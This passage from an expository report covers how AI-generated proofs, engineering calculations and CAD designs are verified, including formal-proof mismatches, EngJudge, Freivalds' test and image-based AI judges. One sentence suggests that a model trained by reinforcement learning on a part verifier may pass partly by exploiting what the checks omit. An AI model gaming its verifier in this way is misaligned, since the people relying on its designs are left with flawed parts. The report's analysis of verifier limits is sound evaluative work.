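The difference comes from a sum in each proof. Both proofs break F into waves whose frequencies k form a two-dimensional grid, then add up the contributions. The written proof sums terms of the form (1 + |k|)⁻³, while the Lean proof uses an exponent of −4, which requires an extra derivative. Such sums over a two-dimensional grid are finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so the written step looks correct, and the Lean proof's exponent is lower than necessary.

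The second, more fundamental mismatch is in the proof that a solution is unique, which has to bound a term involving the difference in pressure between two solutions. The written bound uses only a measure of how much the solutions' velocities differ, while the Lean bound also uses how quickly that difference varies in space. The written proof cites a theorem about operators known as Riesz transforms. The Lean proof avoids that theorem and needs only an easier special case, so Lean has not checked the written proof's use of it.

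Neither mismatch weakens the main result. The kernel checked a complete argument that uses the Lean versions of both bounds, so those versions are strong enough to prove the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to anyone using the paper for something else, such as citing the four-derivative lemma in new work or learning the method behind the pressure bound. Those parts of the paper need the same refereeing as any other written proof.

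The AI model GPT-6 Astra identified both mismatches, each in about three minutes, when asked about the relevant passages. Bastounis and colleagues then worked through the details themselves. This suggests that AI models can be useful for comparing written and formal proofs, although two cases do not show how many mismatches the model would miss.

### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook passage about one polynomial, p, taken from a list of all polynomials in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ with integer coefficients. The passage defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

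The remark is trivial if N exists. If it doesn't, r has no meaning, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, much as its subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would be negative. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

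To be faithful every time, a translator would have to work out whether N exists for any polynomial on the list. Bastounis and colleagues show that this is impossible when k is at least 9:

1. By a known theorem, mathematicians can turn any computer program into a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n.
2. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program fails to halt on at least one input.
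3. No program can decide this in general, even with access to a correct answer for every instance of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input.

The paper then constructs harder versions of the same question, with no limit to their difficulty. It concludes that perfectly faithful translation is, in this sense, harder than any computational problem on its scale of difficulty.

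This conclusion overstates what the theorem implies for ordinary mathematics. The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a good translator would fail on typical papers. A practical translator could decline difficult cases, add "if N exists" to the statement, or ask the author to prove that N exists, as a human referee would. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where both versions of each bound are well defined and a competent reader can compare them.

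### Proof as a social process

Some critics object to relying on machine-checked proofs at all. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem through a social process in which many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They wrote that formal proofs about programs are too long and unreadable to go through that process, so they cannot earn the same trust. DeMillo and Lipton make a similar argument about AI-written mathematics in their 2026 attack on the 722 manuscripts.

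The social process has weaknesses too. Readers miss errors, as Huang and colleagues found when they reread olympiad proofs that experts had marked correct. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. Lean reduces the need for that checking and lets people build on work by strangers. Written proofs also fall well short of the formal ideal that mathematicians often claim for them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper whose proofs strictly follow David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a century ago.

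Machine checking also has its own social process. Many people can study the kernel, write independent checkers and look for bugs, even though nobody reads 20.6 MB of formal proof. Every proof the kernel checks benefits from this work. On the narrow question of whether a conclusion follows from its definitions and axioms, this scrutiny is a better basis for trust than two or three referees reading a long paper.

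The 1979 objection is stronger on meaning and understanding. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* points out, people who read a proof line by line also notice whether the theorem makes sense. Machine checking removes the need for that reading, so someone has to examine the statement separately. A formal proof may also teach its readers nothing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

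In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library can change the meaning of every later theorem that uses it.

One proposed remedy is to publish how much human checking a formal result has had. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* suggests four levels:

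1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The author has also put the statements in separate files, so that others can examine them.
3. A named expert has read the statement and confirmed that it means what the paper claims.
4. Someone has also published an argument that the formal and informal versions agree.

By this standard, OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 were at the second level. The paper compares them with a result from May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version of that proof the same day, and others accepted the result within weeks. The paper treats this as equivalent to the fourth level, although the five had checked the argument by reading it rather than with a formal proof.

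## Checking calculations by doing them again

Just as a valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement, a calculation with correct arithmetic can be wrong because a starting value, an assumption or the formula does not match the real object. Repeating the arithmetic then gives the same wrong answer.

### A beam that passes at the wrong length

Consider a steel beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load. Its deflection, the distance it sags in the middle, is

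δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L is the span between the supports, E is the stiffness of the steel, and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. In this example, w is 10 kN/m, E is 200 GPa and I is 8 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴. The design rule allows a deflection of at most L/250. The drawing gives a span of 8 m, but the AI model doing the calculation reads it as 6 m.

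| | Span misread as 6 m | True span of 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 10.5 mm | 33.3 mm |
| Limit (L/250) | 24 mm | 32 mm |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

A verifier that recalculates from the 6 m span also gets 10.5 mm and confirms the pass. Professional engineering software would do the same given the same span. The result looks plausible, so the only way to find the error is to go back to the drawing.

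Some inputs need re-reading more than others. A 1% error in the load changes the deflection by 1%, but a 1% error in the span changes it by about 4%, so a checker with time to re-read only one number should choose the span. This beam passes at any span up to about 7.9 m.

A wrong assumption can do the same harm even when every number is right. If the model treats the beam's ends as rigidly built into walls, it will use the formula wL⁴/(384EI), which gives a fifth of the correct deflection. At the true span of 8 m, the calculated deflection is then 6.7 mm, and the beam passes easily. To catch this error, the checker has to look at how the supports hold the beam.

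### Reading errors and arithmetic errors

*SoM-1K* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI models on 1,065 problems about loaded bars, shafts, beams and frames. Experts then examined 100 problems that no model had solved and classified the first mistake in each answer. When the model Qwen-VL received the diagram, its first mistake in 34% of cases was failing to extract information from the question. When it received an expert-checked description of the diagram instead, the figure fell to 6%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 10% to 2%.

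These figures are only a rough guide to how often current models misread diagrams, because the models tested are old and the category also includes ignoring an instruction about which method to use. Better reading didn't make these answers correct, because the models went on to make other mistakes. The most common was faulty engineering knowledge, such as giving a force the wrong sign when balancing moments.

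Recalculation is still worthwhile because models make arithmetic mistakes. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, found that these were among the most frequent errors in engineering solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also describe a clear reading error. A diagram showed stops inside a cylinder that would halt a piston partway. The model overlooked them and treated the pressure as constant throughout the compression, so its later calculations did not apply to the device shown.

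### Carrying a penalty forward

Wasiq and colleagues developed a grading method, EngJudge, for errors that spread through a solution in this way. They tested it on EngVQA, their set of 696 engineering problems with diagrams. The model being graded must write its solution in eight labelled stages: the type of problem, the assumptions, the reading of the diagram, the choice of equations, the reasoning, the algebra, the physical interpretation and the final answer. The grading works as follows:

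1. A separate call to an AI judge marks each stage out of 10. It takes off 2 points for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Some errors also cap the stage's score.
2. A program adjusts each stage's score for the stages it depends on. If Y is the stage's own score and m is the average adjusted score of those earlier stages, the adjusted score is Y × m / 10.
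3. The program averages the eight adjusted scores and takes off 2 points for each missing stage.
4. Three more calls check the whole solution for omissions, padding and physically impossible results, each of which can reduce the total.

If the judge treats the misread span as a major error and gives the diagram stage 3 out of 10, a flawless second stage that depends only on the diagram also gets 3. So does a flawless third stage that depends only on the second. A flawless stage that depends equally on the diagram and on a perfect stage gets 6.5.

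The formula can only carry forward a penalty for an error that a judge has found. If the judge also misreads the span as 6 m, the diagram stage gets full marks and no penalty carries forward. EngJudge's judges receive the reference solution, which would give the right span, but a new calculation has no reference solution.

EngJudge produces much lower scores than a single call that marks all eight stages at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions an average of 8.0 in a single call, but 2.9 under EngJudge. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to detailed marking guides, score caps and whole-solution checks, which they say counter a single judge's leniency. Their breakdown suggests that little of the gap comes from finding more errors. Marking the stages separately, before any adjustment, gave an average of 7.2. Carrying penalties forward lowered this to 5.0,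 and the remaining deductions, including those for padding, lowered it to 2.9. The scoring formula therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the drop. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge, as Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same solutions an average of 0.9.

EngJudge's reported agreement with people is weak evidence, despite a correlation of 0.975 and an average difference of 0.67 points. Nine students each reviewed four problems. They saw EngJudge's score for each item and chose one of five options, from "much too low" to "much too high". The researchers then created a "human" score by adding between −2 and +2 points to EngJudge's own. If EngJudge's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, even students who chose at random would have produced a correlation of about 0.9. The students chose "about right" for 48.9% of the items. They had also marked each step as correct or incorrect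 before seeing its score. Those marks would make a better test, but the correlation doesn't use them.

Wan and colleagues compared an AI grader with experts more directly, on 200 problems, and found that they agreed 83% of the time. They decided to have people mark the full set.

EngJudge needs 11 calls to the judge for each solution. It also deducts no marks for a final answer within 5% of the reference, which is reasonable for marking coursework but risky near a safety limit. For the 8 m beam, an answer of 31.8 mm would lose no marks, even though it would make a failing beam appear to pass.

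### Three layers of checks for a structure

Software can do the calculation instead of an AI judge. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a system that designs beams, trusses and frames from a written request. A language model chooses the dimensions and materials, and a finite-element program analyses the result. Such programs divide a structure into many small pieces and calculate how they deform together. The system has three layers of checks, one for each place where an error can enter:

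1. The first layer checks the solver. Ten standard problems, two for each type of structure, have answers from textbook formulas or from separate engineering software. The solver must match them to within 1% to 3%.
2. The second layer checks the model of the structure. A program confirms that the structure has connected parts, supports and loads. The system then draws a preview with the dimensions and asks the user to confirm it before the analysis starts. Luo and colleagues intend this to catch misreadings such as confusing one span with the total length.
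3. The third layer compares the results with limits from building codes, the official rules for safe structures. These include L/250 for the deflection of a simply supported beam, as in the example above, and limits on stress.

If the design breaks a limit, the system prompts the language model to revise it, specifying which limit was broken and by how much. It repeats this up to ten times. The 8 m beam exceeds its deflection limit by about 4%. A slightly deeper section that raises I from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴ would reduce the deflection to 31.7 mm, just inside the limit.

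Luo and colleagues ran the system on 44 design tasks, ten times each. With feedback from an outside calculation, 98.6% of the designs met the code limits. Without it, 56.8% did, whether the language model worked from a single prompt or as part of a team of five AI agents. The roughly six runs that failed with feedback all involved frames, whose layout the system could not change. The system reported these runs as failures instead of passing them.

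The same checker guided the revisions and determined which designs complied, so 98.6% is the rate at which the system satisfied its own checker. In the tests, a script, not a user, answered the confirmation requests with default choices, so nobody could notice a wrong span in the preview. If the system had designed a 6 m beam when the request was for 8 m, the run could still have counted as a success.

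Another 33 tests covered problems such as vague, contradictory or incomplete requests. The system handled 30 at first and all 33 after some fixes. But most of those requests gave it a visible reason to ask a question, which it would not have if the model misread a clear request.

The feedback also reduced the material used in the designs by about 6% and lowered the average of their minimum safety factors from 10.4 to 6.7. This is desirable if the inputs are right, but it leaves less spare strength to absorb an unnoticed misreading.

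The checks cover only flat structures that deform in proportion to their loads. Luo and colleagues say a qualified engineer should still make the final decision.

### Simulating a part before accepting it

Simulation is especially useful for design tasks because they rarely have a single right answer to compare with. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate checking script for each of 101 tasks, from circuits to structures. Each task also has a reference design that meets all the requirements. The reference design guards against a script that rejects everything, but it is little evidence that the script rejects bad designs.

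Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, use simulation both to train and to test models that design solid steel parts. The model writes a program that constructs the part, and the verifier checks it in three stages:

1. It runs the program and confirms that the result is a valid solid.
2. It measures the part's overall length, width and height, and checks that the program contains the required geometric features.
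3. It fixes one end of the part, applies a force to the other, and simulates the effect. The part passes if its stress, displacement and mass are all within the limits.

This verifier works with the solid itself, unlike a judge looking at rendered views. The table gives the percentage of 3,373 test tasks that passed each check. The trained model is Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, shown before and after reinforcement learning with the verifier's results as the reward.

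| Model | Valid solid | Overall size | Stress, displacement and mass | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.8 | 42.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 35.6 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| Ministral, trained on examples | 95.6 | 78.3 | 40.5 | 37.4 |
| Ministral, after reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 94.2 | 59.3 | 58.1 |

A valid solid of the right size may therefore well fail to meet the physical limits, though many of the failures may be parts that were too heavy rather than too weak. Claude Opus 5 met the displacement limit in 46.5% of tasks and the stress limit in 49.9%, but it met all three limits, including the one on mass, in only 8.4%. Cui and colleagues set the mass limit only about 10% above the mass of a known design, which leaves little room for a sturdier one.

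Passing all three stages leaves much unchecked. The verifier measures only the part's overall size, so a hole with the wrong diameter can pass. For stress, it uses the 99th percentile by volume, which ignores the most highly stressed 1% of the material. There is a good reason for this, since simulations often exaggerate stress at sharp corners, but real cracks tend to start there too.

A program also chooses the load without knowing what the part is for. It finds the two surfaces whose centres are farthest apart, fixes the part at one end of the line between them, and pulls on the other end with a force of 100 kN. A bracket that will be under bending loads in use may therefore pass without being tested for bending. The simulation covers only steady loads and small deformations, so it doesn't test for fatigue or buckling. Since reinforcement learning rewarded Ministral for passing these same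 checks, its 58.1% may also include designs that pass because of what the checks omit.

### Checking a large product with random numbers

Recalculating everything can take a lot of work, but for some calculations a checker can be almost certain of the result after doing far less. The classic example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers.

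Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, a single column of n numbers, takes only n². To test the claim that A times B equals C, Freivalds' test works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector r in which each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
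3. Multiply C by r and compare. If the two results differ, C is wrong.
4. If they match, repeat with a new random vector, up to k times in all.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the claimed product C has (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four possible vectors:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
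| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Finds the error |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Finds the error |

*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof that at least half of the vectors reveal the error whenever C is wrong. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d. Changing the entry of r that multiplies d from 0 to 1, with the other entries fixed, changes the row's total by d, so the total cannot be zero both times. At least one vector in each such pair therefore reveals the error.

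A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and passes k independent trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty trials bring this below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the full product. In exact arithmetic, the test never rejects a correct product, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 1, and its true negative rate (TNR) is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

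Repeated runs of an AI judge offer no such guarantee, because they tend to miss the same errors. In Freivalds' test, the random vectors are independent of the error, so the bound holds for every wrong product, including one designed to deceive. The only condition is that the generator commits to C before the checker chooses the vectors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a matrix product from a language model, fixes all three matrices in advance for this reason.

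Freivalds' test takes little work because it allows a tiny chance of error. Chen proved, with AI developing the core of the argument, that any always-correct method of checking products of real matrices takes essentially as much work as multiplying them. The work for the fastest known multiplication method grows roughly as n to the power 2.25, compared with n to the power 2 for Freivalds' test. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), the 2.25 exponent follows from a recent proof by OpenAI, and the previous best was about 2.37.

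### Rounding and the cost in practice

Computers usually round numbers as they calculate, so even a correct product may not match exactly. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) reports a test with eight random vectors and a tolerance of 0.0006. Changing a single bit in a correct product produced a discrepancy of 0.002, and the checker rejected the altered product. With eight vectors, the chance of missing an error above the tolerance is at most 0.4%.

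The saving also depends on the size of the matrices. Ten trials take about 30n² multiplications, or 3% of the full product when n is 1,000 but 30% when n is 100. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on several kinds of processor and found that it took less time relative to the full product as the matrices grew. Faster chips needed larger matrices before the test saved time, because they are built for large products and handle the test's narrow ones less efficiently.

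*Maverick* (2026) points out that checking the product of a matrix and a single vector takes as much work as calculating it. The paper uses Freivalds' test to verify the computations of a language model running on someone else's machine. Its version uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p, and draws each entry of the random vector from all p possible values. One trial then misses an error with probability at most 1/p instead of 1/2.

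### Which calculations allow a random test

Random tests work when the claim is an exact equation that would fail for most random inputs if it were wrong. Algebraic identities are a good example, because two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is 3 and a checker tests one whole number picked at random from 1 to 1,000, a false identity passes with probability at most 0.3%.

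Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 2, the first expression is 3 and the second is 9, so one substitution refutes the claim. The two expressions are equal only at x = 1 and x = −1.

A checker can verify the solutions to some equations without using random numbers. For example, a finite-element program typically solves a large set of linear equations for the displacements in a structure. The checker can substitute the displacements back into the equations, which usually takes much less computation than solving them.

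Such tests cannot show whether the equations describe the right structure. If the program set up the equations for a 6 m beam, the correct solution for a 6 m beam passes every test, even if the real beam is a different length. Choosing a realistic load or deciding how firmly a wall holds the end of a beam is a judgement about the world, which no mathematical identity can check.

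## Judging engineering designs from pictures

A structural simulation uses the part's geometry, but an AI judge usually sees only a few pictures or a drawing of the part. Design software stores a part as exact geometry. In the usual format, a boundary representation, the file lists the part's faces, edges and corners and gives an equation for each surface, such as a plane or a cylinder. The software's geometry kernel, which holds this shape, can use the equations to calculate a volume or the distance between two faces.

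A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, normally receives none of this. It receives a picture of the part, which another program renders by placing a virtual camera, working out which surfaces the camera can see, and turning them into coloured pixels. The picture omits hidden surfaces and shows sizes only roughly.

### A hole that stops 5 mm short

Suppose a design calls for a 40 × 40 × 20 mm block with a 10 mm hole running from top to bottom, but the generator makes the hole only 15 mm deep. From directly above, both versions look like a square with a circle in it. The circle shows the background in the correct block and the floor of the hole in the faulty one, but the two can look alike if the lighting is flat and their colours are similar. Tilting the camera doesn't necessarily help. At more than about 34° from the hole's axis, the camera can't see 15 mm down the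 hole, so it sees only the wall in both blocks.

The kernel can tell the blocks apart easily, but only with the right measurements:

| Measurement | Through hole | Hole 15 mm deep |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 40 × 40 × 20 mm | 40 × 40 × 20 mm |
| Surface area | 6,871 mm² | 6,871 mm² |
| Volume | 30,429 mm³ | 30,822 mm³ |
| Number of faces | 7 | 8 |
| Openings that pass right through | 1 | 0 |

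The surface areas match by coincidence. The block with the through hole has 157 mm² more wall inside the hole, but the other block has a floor in its hole and an unbroken underside, which together add the same area. The volumes differ by 393 mm³, or 1.3%, so a checker with a 5% tolerance on volume would miss the error too.

A picture from below would show the mistake at once. An engineering drawing from the side would too, provided the judge can read it, because such drawings mark hidden edges with dashed lines.

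### Matching a drawing to a part

Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint2CAD*, tested a basic element of that skill. They showed six vision-language models a front-view line drawing of a part and a shaded render, and asked whether both showed the same part. Half of the 1,000 pairs matched. Each render was drawn from one of six directions, chosen at random, so the model usually had to work out how the drawn part would look from another side.

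The six models' accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. None was its maker's strongest model, so these scores don't show the best that AI could do in late 2026. Models with similar accuracy made very different errors. The table gives percentages, first for when the models had to answer in one word, then for when the prompt told them to reason in writing before answering.

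| Model | Matches accepted | Non-matches rejected | Matches accepted, with reasoning | Non-matches rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.3 | 63.7 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.0 | 72.9 | 45.2 | 79.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 31.2 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 35.6 | 95.2 | 38.6 | 94.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 8.6 | 98.2 | 75.8 | 33.1 |

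Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer Yes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and Mistral Small strongly tended to answer No. When the models were prompted to reason about the outline, the proportions, details such as holes and slots, and how the drawing would look from the render's viewpoint, none became significantly more accurate, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by about 5 points. Reasoning mostly changed how readily a model answered Yes. Mistral Small went from rejecting nearly all pairs to accepting most of them, but its accuracy rose by only about 1 point. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna ran with their default reasoning settings, so they may already have reasoned internally before giving their one-word answers.

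Small additions to the drawing also changed the answers. Valverde and colleagues added a width and a height dimension, which made the drawing look more like a real one. Claude Sonnet 5 then accepted 85% of the matching pairs, up from 73%, but it also accepted 67% of the non-matching pairs, up from 46%, so its judgments were worse overall.

Viewpoint had an even larger effect. Claude accepted 98% of matching pairs when the render showed the part from the right, but only 46% when it showed the top. Part of this drop came from Claude answering No more often in general, since it also rejected more non-matching pairs from above (72%, against 49% from the right). But Claude also got worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Youden's index, which is the acceptance rate for matching pairs plus the rejection rate for non-matching pairs, minus 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Claude did better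 with renders from the side than from the front, even though the part has the same outline from the front as in the drawing. Each direction had only about 80 matching pairs, so these rates are approximate.

A second experiment suggests that relating one view to another is the main difficulty. Valverde and colleagues used image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers, to search 10,000 parts for the one shown in a set of six drawings. The best encoder ranked the right part first 65% of the time when each drawing was compared with the render of the same side. A different score that ignored which sides matched reached 43%. Even a crude comparison of filled outlines found the right part 49% of the time when the sides were matched.

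Training Qwen3-VL on 20,000 practice pairs raised its accuracy only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.685 on plain drawings, which could be chance, and from 0.660 to 0.699 on drawings with dimensions. On plain drawings it rejected 93% of non-matching pairs, up from 73%, but accepted only 44% of matching ones, down from 61%. Many of the practice pairs showed different parts with similar outlines, which probably made the model more likely to reject pairs. Its accuracy on a related task, picking the right part from four renders, fell to the level of guessing.

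The non-matching parts in the test were not near copies of the part in the drawing. A block that differed only in the depth of a hole would presumably be harder to reject.

### People who see the same pictures

Judging a design is easier when the judge can compare a render of the candidate with a render of a known correct part. Xie and Ju (2025), in *Text-to-CadQuery*, trained models to write programs that build parts from text descriptions, and used Gemini 3 Flash to decide whether each result plausibly showed the same design as the reference. To check Gemini's judgments, two doctoral students with design experience assessed 180 pairs of renders without seeing its answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 assessed the same pairs.

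The students agreed on 159 pairs, or 88%. The table compares their shared verdict on those pairs with the models' verdicts and with two calculations from the geometry.

| Evaluator | Agreement with both students |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% |
| Shape similarity of at least 0.9 | 77.4% |
| Strict dimensional and topological check | 76.1% |

The AI judges did very well by the usual standard, which is agreement with people. In the 27 cases where Gemini and the similarity score disagreed and the students were unanimous, the students agreed with Gemini 23 times. But the students also saw only pictures, and Xie and Ju report that both they and the AI judges accepted some parts with dimensional errors that only exact measurement detects. Agreement with people is therefore good evidence that two parts look the same, but much weaker evidence that they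 would be interchangeable in a machine.

The similarity score measures how closely points on the two surfaces match after a program scales both parts to the same size. Gemini approved 92% of the outputs that scored at least 0.9, but also 33% of those that scored lower. The strict check works at the original size. It requires:

- each overall dimension to be within 5% of the reference and the volume within 10%
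- the centre of the part's bounding box, the smallest box that encloses it, to be close to the right place
- the same number of separate bodies and of openings that pass right through
- a valid solid.

The block with the shallow hole would meet every requirement except the number of openings.

Pictures from other angles made little difference to Gemini's answers. On 60 pairs, two alternative viewpoints changed 8% and 13% of its verdicts, but its verdicts also varied on 8% of the pairs when it received the same request three times.

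### Defects that judges miss and defects they imagine

Asking whether two parts match shows little about which faults a judge can see. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) asked about nine specific defects in objects that two versions of an AI system had made for video games. The objects are not engineering parts, but several of the defects, such as missing or fused parts, would also ruin a machine component. Human labellers could turn each object and zoom in, while twelve AI judges received a single image combining six views, along with the text request for the object.

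The table gives the judges' average percentages on two sets of objects. For the larger set of 506, the standard was the majority verdict of five trained labellers. For the smaller set of 129, it was the verdicts on which two expert 3D artists agreed.

| Defect | Defects found, larger set | Reports that were right, larger set | Defects found, expert set | Reports that were right, expert set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
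| Missing parts | 35 | 14 | 42 | 32 |
| Wrong pose or placement | 24 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Poor form or surface | 50 | 31 | 53 | 67 |
| Fused or incomplete parts | 27 | 39 | 39 | 27 |
| Extra geometry | 26 | 35 | 42 | 29 |
| Misplaced texture | 19 | 56 | 25 | 86 |

On both sets, the judges often reported parts as missing when they were present, and overlooked most misplaced textures. On the larger set, they also missed about three-quarters of the fused or incomplete parts. A hinge with two fused parts would not move, but it could look perfect in a still picture.

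Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels, because the labellers often disagreed with one another, especially about textures. But the judges also missed many obvious defects. They found 43% of the defects that most labellers considered severe, compared with 36% of all defects. (The paper's text says that they caught about nine-tenths of the severe ones, which its own averages contradict.)

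Zhao and colleagues found that showing a model 14 views worked no better than showing it six, and that adding images of depth or surface direction did not consistently help. The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-6 Astra did best on geometry. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.30 with the labellers', where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored about 0.22.

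### Giving the judge measurements as well as views

Instead of asking a model to estimate a dimension from pixels, a program can ask the kernel. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, describe a system that designs parts from text and combines kernel measurements with pictures:

1. One AI model turns the request into a plan with explicit dimensions and features, and another writes a program that builds the part.
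2. A third component runs the program. The kernel then measures the part's volume, overall size and centre of mass, counts its faces, edges and corners, and checks that it is a valid closed solid.
3. A judge, Claude Opus, receives the request, the program, the measurements and three rendered views. It counts visible features such as bolt holes and compares them with the request.
4. If the judge finds a fault, another model revises the program, up to five times. An invalid solid always fails, whatever the judge decides.

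If the judge is told that the example block has a volume of 30,822 mm³, it still has to calculate the correct volume, 30,429 mm³, from the request. The views would help little because the hole opens upwards, so only one of the three camera angles could show any of its floor.

Barkley and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests and wrote a correct design for each by hand. They mainly measured error by the Chamfer distance between the system's design and the correct one. This is the average squared distance, here in square millimetres, from points on each design's surface to the nearest point on the other's.

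| System | Programs that ran | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 |
| Full system without views | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The typical part was about equally accurate with and without views, but without them a few very bad parts raised the mean error. On the 25 most complex requests, removing the views increased it from 1.42 to 49.68. A part can have a plausible volume and overall size but completely the wrong shape, which is obvious in a picture. The overall averages reported by Barkley and colleagues imply that the mean error on simpler parts also rose, from about 0.5 to about 8, although they say those parts did about as well without views.

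The test shows that views add something to measurements. No version of the system had views alone, so the test can't show how much the measurements add. Comparing the full system with the single attempt doesn't isolate their effect either, because the full system also plans, looks up documentation and revises its work.

Even with both kinds of evidence, the judge accepted a drone frame with small gaps between the arms and the central hub. The gaps were hard to see in the renders and barely affected the overall measurements. Counting the bodies would probably have revealed the gaps, because an arm that doesn't touch the hub is a separate body.

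### Checking how parts fit together

Gaps like these matter most in assemblies, whose parts have to touch in some places and leave room in others. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures such connections directly. Each of the 106 designs, which include chairs, tables and card holders, comes with a list of its components and the joints between them. For joints that need a certain fit, the list also gives the intended clearance and an allowed range.

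The verifier first runs the AI-written program and checks that the components are closed solids that do not intersect. It then identifies each component by comparing its relative position, proportions and number of faces with those of a reference design. To find a rectangular joint, it looks for four walls of one component that face matching walls of another. The clearance in each direction is

clearance = width of the opening − width of the part that fits into it

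A 20 mm tab in a 20.3 mm slot has a clearance of 0.3 mm. If a chair 400 mm wide fills a picture 800 pixels across, that gap takes up about half a pixel, so the picture gives a judge almost no evidence of whether the tab fits.

GPT-6 Astra's programs ran for 99% of the designs, but only 58% of its designs passed every check. The figures were 77% and 35% for GPT-5.5, and 76% and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7. The clearances that the verifier could measure in GPT-5.5's designs were off by 0.48 mm on average, enough to make a tight joint loose or impossible to assemble.

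GPT-5.5 also made the mistake in the block example. Its holes usually had the right diameter, but in some designs they were too shallow. Because the diameter is visible from above and the depth often isn't, a judge working from pictures would tend to check the diameter rather than the depth.

For one of the verifier's checks, a vision-language model judges from a set of engineering drawings whether the design looks useful and stable. It judged 92 of GPT-6 Astra's designs functional and 90 robust, so at least 76 met both criteria. Only 61 passed every check, so at least 15 designs that satisfied the visual judge failed a check on the geometry itself. On 20 designs, the visual judges' scores correlated fairly well with people's, but that agreement doesn't help detect faults that neither can see.

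### Reading a program's state instead of its screen

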